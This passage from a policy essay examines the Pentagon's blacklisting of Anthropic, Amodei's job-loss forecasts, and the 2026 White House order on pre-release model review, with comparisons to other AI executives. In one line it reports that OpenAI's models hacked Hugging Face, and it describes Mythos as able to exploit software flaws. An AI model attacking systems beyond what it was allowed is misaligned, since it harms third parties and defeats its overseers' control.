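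On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where there is no sign of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

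For now, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands, but other agencies may use it. Defence contractors can't use Claude for Pentagon work but can use it elsewhere, as MeriTalk explained after the courts first split in April. Even a complete victory would not bring back the lost business, because Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. In September, the Pentagon said it had stopped using the company's products.

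### What were officials punishing?

The best evidence of what Hegseth wanted is his ultimatum, in which he asked Amodei to accept a contract term, not to stop predicting unemployment, drop his support for state AI laws or change his mind about chip exports. If Amodei had signed on 27 February and repeated the job forecast the next day, Anthropic would almost certainly have avoided being designated a supply-chain risk. The D.C. Circuit took a similar view in April, when it declined to suspend the designation and called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for it. The order appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

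The government said in court that Anthropic could have secretly altered Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have saved the company. But government lawyers made this argument months later to defend the designation, so it is weaker evidence of Hegseth's intentions than the offer he made at the time.

The refusal doesn't explain why the punishment was so broad. A buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a company that had criticized them, and the language of the posts and Michael's memo supports her. Her argument from timing is weaker. She stressed that the punishment came the day after Amodei's statement, but it also came on the day of Hegseth's deadline, and probably would have even if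 Amodei had refused privately.

Amodei's statement of 26 February was an example of executive candor, because he told the public that his company's product was not safe for certain uses. If Lin is right, the government punished him partly for that. But unlike an executive who forecasts unemployment, he was also telling a large customer what it could not do.

Party politics probably made the punishment harsher. Trump wrote of "Leftwing nut jobs", and Hegseth promised to move to a "more patriotic service". In a memo to staff that leaked in March, Amodei said the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump, for supporting AI regulation and for keeping its limits on military use. But Amodei had backed Harris in 2024, and the government still gave Anthropic approvals in 2025, so his politics alone did not keep the company out.

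Anthropic's general warnings about AI barely came up in the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth mocked the company's "rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", a movement many people associate with fear of an AI catastrophe. The Pentagon's official record also includes the January essay in which Amodei repeated his prediction about entry-level jobs. But the essay also discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons, and those are the only passages Lin mentions in her account of the dispute.

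The timing makes Amodei's support for state regulation a poor explanation for the designation, because the Pentagon made its $200 million award weeks after he attacked the moratorium. His views on chip exports fit the timing a little better. About a month before the designation, he compared selling advanced chips to China to arming North Korea. But neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned chips in their posts, and some Republican senators shared Amodei's view of the exports.

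The export controls of June 2026 probably had a different cause. According to Fortune, Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the controls. The administration asked OpenAI to hold back a model in the same month, which suggests officials were worried about what the newest models could do. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune that anyone who builds something powerful enough to scare people should expect the government to take an interest. Anthropic's warnings may have added to that worry. If so, the company was hurt by a concern it had tried to create, since it was asking that same month for a federal power to stop unsafe releases.

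### Altman and Musk gave similar warnings

Other executives have warned about AI in terms at least as dire without a comparable penalty. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and in 2023 he and Amodei signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. In February 2025, while working for Trump, Musk put the chance of annihilation at about 20%.

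| | Amodei | Altman | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned that AI could end humanity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warned of large job losses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California safety bills | Anthropic endorsed SB 53 | OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and SB 53 | Supported SB 1047 |
| Relationship with Trump | Backed Harris in 2024 | Gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration | Spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to elect Trump |
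| Pentagon's "all lawful uses" | Refused | Reportedly accepted | Reportedly accepted |

Musk is the more useful comparison. Like Amodei, he warned about both catastrophe and job loss, and he supported SB 1047, a stricter bill than the one Anthropic endorsed, but his companies kept their government work. So neither alarming statements nor support for a state law is enough to get a company blacklisted. Amodei differs from both men in his politics and in his answer to the Pentagon, and this comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

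Musk's quarrel with Trump offers some evidence about the cause. In June 2025 Musk attacked the president's budget bill, and Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. Musk's statements about the dangers of AI had never provoked anything similar. Trump did not carry out the threat, and in July xAI received a Pentagon award with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. Disloyalty was apparently enough to provoke a threat, but not a designation.

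Three executives are a small sample, and they differ in ways the table doesn't show. The government would struggle to replace SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which launches many of its satellites. In January 2025 Altman stood beside Trump to announce a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centers, which gave Trump obvious reasons to overlook an old warning from him. Altman's starkest warnings also came before Trump's second term, while Amodei continued to issue his during it.

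OpenAI's better relationship with officials didn't protect it from every restriction. In June, it was asked to hold back its model. Good relations may help a company avoid punishment for what its leaders say, but not restrictions based on officials' worries about its products.

### Moreno's letter

Moreno's letter of 5 October 2026 is the clearest case of an elected official attacking the warnings themselves. *Senator Bernie Moreno accuses Anthropic's Amodei of 'alarmist' AI talk* (Stan, 2026) describes the letter's evidence. Moreno cited Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", and noted that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. He also cited Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei had put the chance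 of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings in a product that might lead to their extinction. The question is fair, and Anthropic's safety-minded critics had asked versions of it for years. But Moreno wanted Amodei to change his tone and talk more about how AI could defend the country. If the danger is real, a company about to sell shares to the public has good reason to describe it, and omitting it could be illegal.

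The letter itself posed little threat to Anthropic. One senator can't cancel a contract or block a share offering, although a senator from the president's party can encourage people who can. Three weeks later, Anthropic published a filing for investors that included much of what Moreno had complained about.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic sent regulators a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June and made the document public on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company wrote that its public positions and "statements by our executives" had attracted criticism from influential politicians and might continue to do so. The company listed possible consequences, including investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions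 for its staff.

Anthropic did not name Trump, but it listed its current disputes and risks, such as the Pentagon case, a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the chance that the export controls would return. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios's conclusion that the company had no plans to change its behaviour. Anthropic told investors that it had supported political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and expected to continue.

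Companies list risk factors broadly because they can be liable for what they leave out. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the company omitted a fact that would have mattered to them, and the company can be liable even if the omission was an honest mistake. Listing a danger that never arrives carries almost no legal risk, so lawyers include nearly everything they can think of. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300.

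Other companies write similar warnings. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) notes that SpaceX also told investors that worse relations with government agencies could damage its business. Anthropic's statement that its executives could make it a political target was more unusual, but it doesn't measure how likely that is or how much it would cost. Because Anthropic was suing the government for retaliation at the time, it could hardly have told investors that it saw no such danger.

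Anthropic could document the criticism, the designation and the lawsuits. It had weaker support for its prediction that officials might single it out for its views on safety. The evidence from February and March supports a narrower prediction, that officials may punish the company for publicly refusing something they want.

Years of candor, including employees' public statements, had also made it legally risky for Anthropic to play down AI's dangers in its filing. The State of AI, a website about the industry, noted that Hubinger's public estimate would have contradicted the filing if the company had played down the risk of extinction. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

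### The losses beside the growth

Government contracts brought in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to the prospectus that Deccan Chronicle described. The Pentagon agreement averaged at most $100 million a year over two years, which was about 1.4% of Anthropic's $7 billion annualized revenue in October 2025 and about 0.15% of its $65 billion annualized revenue in August 2026.

Hegseth's order of 27 February threatened much more than that. It barred military contractors from all business with Anthropic, which put pressure on many of the company's ordinary corporate customers. More than a hundred of them told Anthropic they were worried about the designation, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to another company's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026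 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The estimate is plausible because most large companies either sell to the military or work with others that do, though Anthropic gave it while asking for the court's protection.

Lin blocked the order after 27 days, so most of that loss never happened. Investors seem to have agreed that the danger was manageable. Particle News reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of about $965 billion, up from about $60 billion the previous summer. 1789 Capital, an investment firm linked to Donald Trump Jr., abandoned a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, but that would have been at most about 1.5% of the $65 billion. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI in the AI race, mainly because of its early focus on business customers.

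The government's lawyers used this growth to argue that the designation had not stigmatized Anthropic. Lin gave the argument little weight because the growth came after she had suspended the penalties, and she was right that it can't show what the original order would have done. But the Pentagon's exclusion under the 2018 law remained in force throughout, and Anthropic's annualized revenue still rose by $18 billion between May and August, so the company could clearly survive the exclusion. Nobody can say how much faster it would have grown otherwise, or whether a reputation for standing up to the Pentagon brought in some customers.

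The growth also made any future mistake more expensive. Moreno wrote that investors were discussing a valuation close to $2 trillion, about 42 times revenue. At that multiple, losing the Pentagon's $100 million a year would reduce Anthropic's value by about $4 billion, or 0.2%. Losing $3 billion a year from contractors would reduce it by $126 billion, or about 6%.

Anthropic depends far more on being allowed to sell its newest models than on selling to the Pentagon. A one-week delay to a major new model could cost it more than the Pentagon agreement was worth in a year. An administration that wanted to punish Anthropic could do far more damage by imposing export controls than by cancelling a contract.

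## Did the warnings change policy, and did the attacks change what executives say?

Members of Congress quoted Amodei's job forecast when they asked for better data on AI and employment, but there is little sign that it changed any law. The White House did change course in spring 2026, when it began planning to review advanced models before their release. The main reason seems to have been Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials who had dismissed warnings about such models for years began planning the reviews within weeks of seeing Mythos.

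Amodei repeated his forecast of job losses despite the attacks of 2025, first in November of that year and again in January and June 2026. Some other executives started to sound more optimistic about jobs, but probably because the public had turned against AI rather than because of the attacks.

### Who quoted the forecast in Congress

Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that he was speaking out to jolt the government and other AI companies into preparing. The clearest response came on 5 November, when Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, announced a bill on AI and jobs. It would make major companies and federal agencies tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and the department would publish the figures. According to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025), the senators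 cited Amodei's forecast, among others, as the impetus for the bill.

The proposal was also close to what Anthropic wanted. Three weeks earlier, Clark had urged worried citizens to force AI companies to share economic data. "Good policy starts with good data," Warner said in Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). But the bill would put most of the work on employers, who would have to decide for themselves which layoffs were due to AI. Existing layoff counts are hard to trust for the same reason.

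Hawley also made the forecast sound better supported than it was. In *Hawley, Warner to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Revealing Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), he said "experts project AI could drive unemployment up to 10-20%" within five years. He kept Amodei's "could", but that sentence didn't mention that the range matched a forecast by Amodei, whose company sells AI. Hawley added that AI was already replacing American workers, which Amodei thought was probably not yet happening.

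Hawley and Warner had recently worked together on a bill to ban AI chatbots for children, so they were already looking for ways to regulate AI. Amodei gave them a number to cite and probably influenced which problem they took up next.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had used Amodei's forecast a month earlier, but he hardly needed it, because his staff had produced a larger estimate. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report he commissioned from the minority staff of the Senate HELP Committee, claims that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The staff got this figure by asking ChatGPT to go through the government's job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could do. The figure is about 60% of all US jobs, and between four and ten times the extra unemployment that Amodei's forecast implies.

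Most of those losses would not fall on junior office workers either. Six of the ten occupations with the largest predicted losses are in fast food, shops, warehouses and home care. The staff quoted Amodei alongside a 2023 estimate from the consultancy McKinsey and a remark by Musk, then conceded that "no one knows exactly what will happen". They proposed a 32-hour working week, for which Sanders had introduced a bill in 2024, and a "robot tax" on large corporations, which resembles Amodei's token tax. Sanders would very likely have published something similar if Amodei had said nothing. When senators discussed the report at a hearing, Democrats stressed protecting workers and Republicans stressed innovation, much as they would have before the forecast.

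Anthropic had more success with state laws on safety. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei credits the company with helping to pass SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315. None of these laws was a response to the job forecast. Anthropic also lobbied for them, so we can't tell from their passage what its public warnings achieved alone. Amodei wrote that in the years before 2026 it was hard to convince most policymakers and companies that anything but a hands-off approach made sense, and that disclosure laws "felt like all that was possible".

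### What the public already thought

Americans were worried about AI and jobs well before May 2025. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, 64% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, three months after the forecast, found that 71% were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the first measured expectations and the second measured concern. Even if they could, a seven-point rise in a year could have had many causes besides one interview.

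By August 2026, Pew reported that young adults had become more wary of AI and feared for jobs. *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI* (Wilkins, 2026) cites the Pew article as a sign that Americans had tired of the technology industry in general. Employers in AI-exposed occupations were also hiring fewer young adults than usual, so graduates struggling to find work had reason to worry regardless of Amodei's warnings.

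### Why the White House began reviewing models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced it would limit the release of Mythos Preview because of what the model could do to other people's software. About 50 companies got access. On 17 April Fortune (2026) carried an Associated Press report that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, planned to meet Amodei about the model. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude seven weeks earlier.

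The administration's actions toward Anthropic soon conflicted. Platformer noted that some officials were phasing out Anthropic's products while others were trying to get Mythos into more agencies. Citing security concerns, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos access to 120 companies. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for security flaws in Microsoft's software.

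By early May the Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's testing order on its first day, was considering a formal review of new models before they went on sale. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its plans, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models.

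Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already on planes (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Sacks, who had left his post in March, had telephoned Trump that morning and reportedly argued that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and hand China the lead. Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). A source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

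The draft let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, which gave Sacks's side a practical argument about delay. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every review took the full 90 days, officials would be reviewing about six models at any time. A 30-day limit would reduce that to about two.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, with the limit cut to 30 days. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes it as a shift away from the administration's hands-off approach, and says that Anthropic's announcement about Mythos had caused alarm in Washington. But the shift was small. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lets developers choose whether to give the government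 access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. A separate clause rules out any mandatory licence.

The order covers only cybersecurity, though Anthropic's leaders had also warned about biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and unemployment. The White House had not changed its position on state laws either. Platformer cites reports that in April, while some officials were worrying about Mythos, others were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on AI safety and transparency.

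### A demonstration where speeches had failed

Mythos was more convincing to officials than a speech because they could test it on a piece of software and see whether it found real flaws, whereas nobody can check a forecast about 2030 in 2026. The danger also affected systems they were already responsible for, such as government networks and banks. And Anthropic was holding back a product it could have sold widely, which made its concern more believable than another interview would have. Amodei made a similar point in his June essay, writing that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable" in the last few months.

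However, one of the sources for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that before Mythos appeared, officials were already working on a related plan for the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments use. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also matched Mythos's abilities within weeks, so the White House would have faced the same problem by then even if Anthropic had never existed.

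The earlier warnings may still have affected what officials did once they were frightened. Officials already had a precedent for pre-release testing in Biden's order, and a Commerce Department center still did it. People who worried about AI safety had argued for both. In Trump's own coalition, the former White House strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies urged him to go further and make testing mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute their request to a deep suspicion of Silicon Valley, which the industry's own talk of danger must have added to.

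OpenAI's change of heart on SB 53 followed a similar course, since it came only after the company's own models had hacked Hugging Face.

### Trump's autumn and the November elections

Trump's statements that autumn suggest Mythos had changed a policy more than it had changed his views. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

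These remarks are less contradictory than they sound. Someone who accepts voluntary security tests but rejects binding rules could make all of them except perhaps the first, and the June order takes that same position. But the remarks are weak evidence that Amodei had persuaded Trump of anything, and they address security and catastrophe, not entry-level jobs.

Job losses from AI played a small part in the midterm elections. The law firm WilmerHale noted that candidates of both parties campaigned on them, as well as on utility bills and children's use of chatbots. On election day, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. Some who chose the economy may have been worried about losing a job to AI, but most voters expressed concern about the price of gas and groceries.

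AI affected voters more visibly through data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that big majorities opposed building them in their own community. In Ohio's Senate race, those opponents voted for Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won, according to exit polls from CBS News (2026). Brown also led among younger voters, independents and people unhappy with the economy, so the exit polls don't show that data centers decided the race. Transformer concluded after the elections that AI did not seem to have swung votes outside some local contests and ballot measures.

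Amodei had argued in June that hostility to data centers was largely "a symbol or outlet" for wider economic fears about AI. If he is right, his forecast may have mattered in November without showing up in any poll, and opposition should be strongest among people whose jobs AI threatens, wherever they live. But people also dislike nearby data centers for ordinary reasons, such as electricity bills, water use and air pollution. If opposition depends mainly on distance from the site, those reasons are probably enough to explain it.

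### Amodei in May and June 2026

Sacks's attack had no visible effect on Amodei's public forecasts over the following winter. Amodei repeated his forecast on *60 Minutes* a month later, and in January he published a 20,000-word essay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought the essay was more valuable for its remedies than its warnings.

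Amodei sounded different on 5 May 2026, when he shared a stage in New York with JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he invoked the Jevons paradox, the idea that cheaper work can lead to more of it. "If you automate 90% of the job," he said, "then everyone does the 10% of the job."

He combined this with Amdahl's law, a computer science rule for how much speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If AI does 90% of a job instantly and a person does the rest at the old pace, the job takes a tenth of the time, so output can rise at most tenfold. At 99% the limit is a hundredfold. The person stays useful while any part of the job is left, but everyone keeps a job only if customers want ten or a hundred times as much output. The argument fails at 100%, because the person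 has nothing left to do.

Amodei quickly cautioned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and that straining the economy in this way could cause "this big disruption". He also said that companies could do the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the same resources, which takes creativity. He and Dimon both supported retraining and some protection for lost wages. Dimon suggested using the aid for workers displaced by the North American Free Trade Agreement as a model, but conceded that it hadn't worked because the benefits were too hard to get.

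A month later Amodei sounded grim again, writing in his June essay that there was a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this "may be an intrinsic property of the technology". If so, job loss would follow from building machines that broadly copy human thinking, rather than from bad management or slow retraining. In a footnote he warned that the pace of AI might overwhelm the Jevons paradox. He denied wanting to be a "prophet of doom" and said Anthropic tried to help customers do more with the staff they had.

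Unlike the May 2025 forecast, the passage gives no number or date, so no one can check it in 2030. But Amodei again predicted 10–20% unemployment and the loss of half of entry-level office jobs in an ABC News interview at about the same time, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026).

He also answered the charge that he was using fear to sell AI. He told Bloomberg's Emily Chang that he discussed remedies in every interview, but that social media reduced him to three-second clips. "I am still of the same order of concern," he said. His complaint is fair in the case of the original Axios interview, which included one remedy, the token tax. In the June essay he rejected the industry's view that AI needed "better marketing", and called public concern "democratic accountability working as it should".

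### Had he changed his mind?

Lichtenberg suggested two explanations for the gentler tone in May. Amodei might have learned something, or his bleak forecasts might have become too damaging while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon and facing possible new rules.

A forecaster who changes his mind because of new evidence normally lowers the figure or moves the date, and Amodei did neither. New evidence would have been a good reason to change his message. Unemployment was still low, and Anthropic's head of economics had found no relative rise in it among workers exposed to AI, though he did see signs of weaker hiring of young people.

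Political pressure fits the timing better. In early May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's new models despite the supply-chain risk designation, so Amodei had reason to sound agreeable. But he returned to his harsher message in June, when he still had reason to fear the government. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models that month.

Both explanations assume that Amodei changed his message in May and changed it back in June, but the dates make that doubtful. His interview with Chang, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), aired on 10 June. In it he repeated the forecast about half of entry-level jobs and, seconds later, made the argument about automating 90% of a job. But a photograph of the interview in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (2026) is dated 30 April. Unless Chang filmed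 the section on jobs later, Amodei gave the grim forecast five days before the supposedly softer event in New York.

He had also made versions of this argument before, in early 2025 and in his January essay, where he then explained why he expected worse from AI.

A simpler explanation is that the audiences differed. The New York event was Anthropic's briefing on financial services, and a bank considering Claude would rather hear that it makes staff more productive than that it replaces them. The June essay was about government policy, and legislators need a reason to prepare. Choosing what to stress for each audience is normal, and Amodei did mention the risk in New York. But it is still a weakness in executive candor, because the people in finance who decide whether to replace junior analysts are among those who most need the full warning.

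### How other executives talk about jobs

The table compares five executives before and after Sacks's attack in October 2025. Altman's later remarks come from *AI's big messaging pivot*, an essay by the economics writer Noah Smith (2026). Huang's earlier view comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario* (2025), and his later one from The News International. Senate HELP Committee minority staff quote Musk's 2024 remark, and Wilkins quotes Zuckerberg's 2026 remark.

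| Executive | Before October 2025 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | Whole categories of jobs may disappear, and it will be painful | The purpose of AI is not to take jobs, and AI chief executives who say it will are "tone-deaf" |
| Huang, Nvidia | AI will create many more and better jobs | The idea that AI will wipe out half of all jobs is "ridiculous" |
| Musk, xAI | "Probably none of us will have a job" | Work will be optional within 10 to 20 years |
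| Jassy, Amazon | AI will shrink Amazon's corporate workforce | Amazon's layoffs of October 2025 were not really due to AI |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Criticized rivals who want AI to automate all valuable work | Found it "surprising" that AI developers' talk is "so filled with doom" |

Only Altman clearly changed his message. Huang and Zuckerberg were already optimists and became more vocal. Musk still expected work to disappear but described that future as pleasant. Jassy was answering a narrower question about one round of layoffs, and he had reason to choose his words carefully because he had just dismissed thousands of people.

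Even Altman's change was partial. Smith calls it "more evolution than revolution", since Altman had already moved a long way from his 2014 warning that technology could leave many people idle. The change also came in spring 2026, about half a year after Sacks's posts, which had never targeted OpenAI. The version of Smith's essay republished in Asia Times includes the cynical explanation that AI companies changed their message because they had become unpopular. Altman's use of "tone-deaf" supports that explanation, since calling someone tone-deaf is a complaint about how a statement sounds, not whether it is true. Altman also had a competitive reason to embarrass a rival.

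At least one executive's public statements became more alarming. In early 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said that AI would automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months. His prediction was about tasks, not jobs, but its deadline is much shorter than Amodei's. If Sacks had frightened executives out of discussing automation, Suleyman should have been among the first to stop, because Microsoft is a large government contractor.

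None of this covers executives who never spoke. Axios wrote in May 2025, five months before Sacks's attack, that chief executives were afraid to talk about AI and jobs. His posts can't have caused that fear, though perhaps they were worried about their own employees or their share price. The attack may have given them another reason to keep quiet, but an executive who decides against giving an interview leaves no record of it.

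### How to measure an effect

A poll asking the same question just before and just after 28 May 2025 could have shown whether the forecast changed public opinion. Researchers could partly make up for the lack of one with an experiment that shows people the forecast with Amodei's name, the forecast attributed to "experts" as in Hawley's version, or no forecast, and then asks whether they support retraining or a tax on AI companies. If Amodei's version changed people's answers more than the anonymous one, that would suggest a warning is more persuasive when it comes from someone who sells the product.

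The best evidence of Amodei's influence on Congress would be drafts and emails from Hawley's and Warner's offices. If their staff began work on the bill before the interview, he supplied little more than a quotation. Researchers could also count bills on AI and employment before and after May 2025, and compare them with bills on chatbots and children, about which he had made no famous forecast. The number of employment bills would have to grow faster to suggest that he made a difference. Passing the reporting bill, or issuing an executive order on jobs like the one on cybersecurity, would be a bigger achievement than any number of citations.

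A full record of what executives said would show the effect of the attacks more reliably than a handful of quotations, which can mislead. A researcher could collect every public statement about AI and jobs that the heads of the 50 largest technology companies made in the six months before and after 14 October 2025, and sort the statements by audience. If Sacks silenced people, warnings should fall within weeks, most of all at companies that depend on federal contracts or permits. If unpopularity was the cause, the decline should come later, follow the polls, and be just as large at companies with no government business.

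Amodei's own statements also need sorting by audience and date. If he usually gives customers milder warnings than he gives legislators, the audience explains the difference. If his warnings to everyone became milder after February 2026, when the government tried to cut Anthropic off, pressure would be the better explanation, and the interviews he gave that June would be exceptions.
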